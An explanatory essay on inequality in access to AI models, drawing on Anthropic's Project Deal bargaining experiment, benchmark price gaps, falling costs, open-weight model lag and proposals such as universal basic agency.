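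### A market with stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured what happened when some people had a weaker agent than others. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging system, and nobody could intervene.

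Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants learned how the versions differed only after answering a survey. Only one version led to real exchanges. Everyone in it had Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

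The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item offered for sale was sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
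| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

A weaker agent cost sellers about 13% and buyers about 12% of the average price, which was $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold the same stone for $35.

People didn't notice the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Someone who can't tell that an agent is losing them money has no reason to pay for a better one, so the loss could persist even among people who can afford a better agent.

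Participants couldn't make up for a weak model with better instructions either. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by sellers who gave that instruction. Anthropic notes that this conflicts somewhat with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that instructions do affect how well agents perform.

The participants were volunteers from one company selling used goods to colleagues, and Anthropic compared its largest and smallest models rather than a paid plan and a free one. Opus may also have found better trading opportunities, which would exaggerate its effect on prices. But Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, so the difference in the number of deals is hard to explain by anything other than the model.

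The amounts were small, roughly $2.50 a deal, so someone who paid $200 a month for a better agent would need about 80 deals a month to recover the fee. A 12% loss on a $15,000 car would be $1,800, but the experiment doesn't show that the percentage would hold for larger purchases.

### The gap between top and mid-priced models

Artificial Analysis combines many tests into a general score, the Intelligence Index, and scores programming separately. The table compares OpenAI's top model with its mid-priced one on three dates in 2026. The November gaps are approximate because they come from the changes Artificial Analysis reported for each model.

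| Date | Top model | Mid-priced model | Mid-priced rate as a share of top rate | General gap | Programming gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | none | 2 points |
| 29 September | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | 25% | about 5 points | about 5 points |

In early September, paying for the top model brought no gain on the general index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In programming, Astra cost no more than GPT-5.6 Sol despite its higher price per token, because it used a third as many tokens. An average task on the general index cost $3.26 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.72 with GPT-6.1 Sol, a difference of $2.54, according to Artificial Analysis' report on GPT-6.1 Sol (2026). If a one-point lead meant one more success in every hundred tasks, each extra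 success would cost $254, which a law firm might pay but a student would not.

By November, the gap had widened. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra had improved more than Sol on the general index. Sol had also got worse at programming, mostly because it left important facts out of its answers to questions about software. But Sol nearly matched Astra on a robotics test, scoring 78 to Astra's 79, and was slightly less likely to guess when it didn't know a fact (55% compared with 59%). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work, which fits most of these results.

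A high general score doesn't guarantee that a model can do useful work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested those two models and four others on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that lead its benchmark index. A gap of a few points on an index may therefore be a poor guide to how much a user loses by choosing the cheaper model.

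The index also has little relevance to people on free or $20 plans, because Artificial Analysis runs models at their highest effort settings and pays for as many tokens as they need, while a subscriber may run out of allowance halfway through a job. Its scores also don't measure how much money, time or credit anyone loses by using the lower-scoring model. Project Deal measured the loss directly, but only for bargaining.

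### How soon the best becomes cheap

The strongest argument against worrying about price is that the exclusion is temporary. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games over time. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

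On average, the price of a fixed score fell 13-fold a year. If a price falls by a factor of *r* each year, the number of months it takes to fall from *P*₀ to *P*₁ is:

12 × ln(*P*₀ ÷ *P*₁) ÷ ln(*r*)

At the average rate, a price takes about 15 months to fall 25-fold, from $500 to $20. But prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declines steadily from the first figure to the second, a newly reached capability would go from $500 to $20 in about 10 months.

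Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline. Zhu's quality-adjusted index of list prices, which covers 3,208 models from 86 providers, fell by 0.73 log points a year, meaning prices roughly halved each year. The difference is probably because Roodman and Bye counted only the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu included providers whose prices were far from the lowest. A user who always switches to the best bargain will see prices fall faster than they do across the market as a whole.

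| Yearly fall in price | Source of the rate | $500 to $20 | $200 to $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-fold | Roodman and Bye, just after a score is first reached | 9 months | 6 months |
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye, average | 15 months | 11 months |
| 4.7-fold | Roodman and Bye, two years later | 25 months | 18 months |
| About 2.1-fold | Zhu | 53 months | 38 months |

Zhu's estimate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those that may have leaked into the models' training data changed it by 0.49 log points a year, or two-thirds of its size.

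All these times assume that a benchmark score is a fair measure of the user's work, that past rates continue, and that the user's monthly number of tasks stays the same. They also assume that companies pass lower costs on to subscribers. Companies have mostly kept monthly fees the same and changed what they buy, so "$500 to reach $20" would mean that the $20 plan includes everything the $500 plan includes today. The $500 plan mainly adds speed and a larger allowance, and tests of a fixed score don't measure either.

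Prices for a given level of performance can also fall much faster. In Artificial Analysis's November 2026 tests, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's general score at about 15% of the cost per task. Artificial Analysis had published its first Astra results 75 days earlier. At the average rate of a 13-fold fall per year, that drop would have taken about nine months. Sol still trailed Astra on the programming index, so programmers had to keep waiting for equal performance at a lower price.

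AI prices are falling, but the newest models aren't getting cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but that the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose. Zhu likewise found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token got cheaper. A user with $20 a month can therefore do more each year but may still be unable to afford that year's best model.

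### How far behind open-weight models are

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't raise the price or withdraw it. Raschka measured each release's lag as the time from the first day that a closed model on sale had scored as high to the day the weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
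| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Developers of closed models may have had equally strong models in private before they sold them, so the technical lag could be longer. But Raschka's measure is the right one for a user who could only buy what was on sale.

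Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, but its estimate is close to others, including the roughly four months that Epoch AI found. Mozilla found that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones could. At that ratio, if a closed model can do a job that takes a person 12 hours, the best open model can do one that takes about seven. For jobs shorter than that, it makes little difference which one the user has.

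Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. That may not happen, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025.

A model can match another's benchmark score without being as useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, even though its release alarmed investors in American AI companies. However, they think Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming jobs on which Anthropic built its revenue. They also warn against measuring progress over several years with a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the abilities that mattered when it was designed. On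 that view, an excluded programmer in early 2025 waited much longer than 130 days for a useful substitute, and one in 2026 has had a shorter wait.

### When being behind matters more than being good

Whether the wait matters depends on whether the user is competing with anyone, because the value of a model in a competition depends on what the other side has. A student who wants to understand a proof gains as much from a clear explanation even if someone else has a better model.

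Suppose the length of tasks that top models can do keeps doubling every 5.5 months. A person who is always *L* months behind will face rivals whose models can do tasks longer by this factor:

2^(*L* ÷ 5.5)

With a 15-month delay, the top models can do tasks 6.6 times as long as the person's model can. If the top models can now do 12-hour tasks, the person's model can do tasks of about 1.8 hours. A year later, the person's model could do 8-hour tasks and the rivals' could do 54-hour tasks. The person would be better off than before but still behind by the same factor, and cheaper tokens for last year's models wouldn't change that. With a delay of 75 days, the time Sol needed to match GPT-6 Astra, the factor would be only about 1.4.

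In bargaining, part of the benefit of a better agent comes at the other side's expense. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both were Opus, though some of that gap may reflect different goods. If every buyer upgraded, sellers would lose their advantage, and both sides would be paying for a stronger model partly to keep the terms they had before. But Opus also made more deals, and a trade usually benefits both people.

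The loss is also limited. If a seller tells an agent not to go below $30, a buyer's agent can't talk it down to $20, and once both agents understand a simple deal, a stronger agent may have little more to gain. For reasons like these, Sharp and colleagues expect that a good-enough model may be sufficient for most basic uses. Skill matters more in complex contracts and lawsuits.

Relying on an older model is riskier in security. A small firm that checks its program with last year's model may fix every flaw that model can find and still be open to an attacker whose newer model finds just one more. The firm's safety depends on the attacker's model as much as its own, so cheaper access to old models doesn't protect it. Granting access by vetting rather than price can help. For example, Anthropic gave selected organisations credits for Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws before attackers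 had a comparable model.

If two research groups are working on the same problem, the one with the stronger model may publish first, and the other gets little credit for reaching the result a year later. The public loses much less, since it gets the result either way. AI companies are in a similar race, and they can use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else has them. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought this advantage was noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, the companies could pull further ahead of everyone else even while old models get cheaper.

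How much the excluded lose depends partly on what they would have had without AI. A tenant arguing alone against a landlord's lawyer is badly outmatched. With a $20 model, the tenant may be much closer to an even match, even if the landlord has a $500 one. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is worse than existing kinds, and argues that agents could reduce online platforms' power over their users. It mentions two proposed remedies, a basic service for everyone and credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials could work in a market for used bicycles, but a tenant can't choose the landlord's agent.

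### A right of access

Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, argue that access to AI shouldn't depend only on what people can pay. Companies train models mostly on knowledge the public produced, including books, research and online writing. Copyrights and patents expire because society has a claim on that knowledge, and public libraries make it available to both rich and poor. They conclude that a company that sells the resulting models only to those who can afford them is privatising something the public made.

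Another argument is that success in education and work would depend more on money and less on merit, because someone who buys a premium model can borrow abilities that others spent years acquiring. The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies but doesn't guarantee anyone access.

The argument from public knowledge doesn't clearly support a right to the strongest model. A novelist who learned to write from library books can still sell a novel. Developers also add chips, paid experts and long courses of reinforcement learning, so the public's contribution might justify a tax on their profits or cheap access to a basic model. Under the patent analogy, developers could even have a period of exclusivity. Patents usually last 20 years, while Roodman and Bye's rates suggest that top AI performance stays expensive for a year or two.

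Crowcroft and colleagues expect free access to shrink as demand outgrows supplies of energy and network capacity. They illustrate this with 1.47 billion phones each sending 60 requests a second, or 88 billion in total, which would require every phone to run at its peak at once. So far, OpenAI has gone the other way, removing the cap on free text messages in August 2026. But Crowcroft and colleagues are correct that a right to unlimited AI use would be hard to honour while chips are scarce, and they propose balancing access against energy use.

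Sharp and colleagues describe a more modest version called universal basic agency. It draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that justice requires giving everyone a fair share of the things people need whatever their aims. Everyone would have an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had better agents or more of them. Governments could provide the agents or subsidise private services. California State University negotiated a chatbot licence for less than $2 per person a month. At that price, a government would pay under $24 million a year for each million people. An agent that works for hours would cost far more.

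A basic service would reduce absolute losses more than relative ones. Someone with a basic agent would still be at a disadvantage against someone with a premium one, so the government would have to keep improving the service as the best models improved.

The main objection to limiting prices is that premium buyers pay for developing the next model. Roodman and Bye suggest that prices fall so fast at first because companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up. Without that premium, companies would have less reason to spend heavily on reaching a new level first. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If lower prices slowed that spending, the people whom prices now exclude would also wait longer for future cheap models.

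The objection applies more to token rates than to premium subscriptions. Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions bring in about a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, which would be about $1 billion of the $10.6 billion it earned in the second quarter. Most of the money for new models therefore comes from businesses that pay by the token. A discount for students or small research groups would put little of that revenue at risk, as long as businesses couldn't use it.

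Forcing companies to serve everyone equally would do more harm. Sharp and colleagues warn that requirements to share computing power could divert it from large projects that benefit society, and that a government that relied on a single provider could weaken competition. Competition among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers is a large part of why last year's best performance is cheap.
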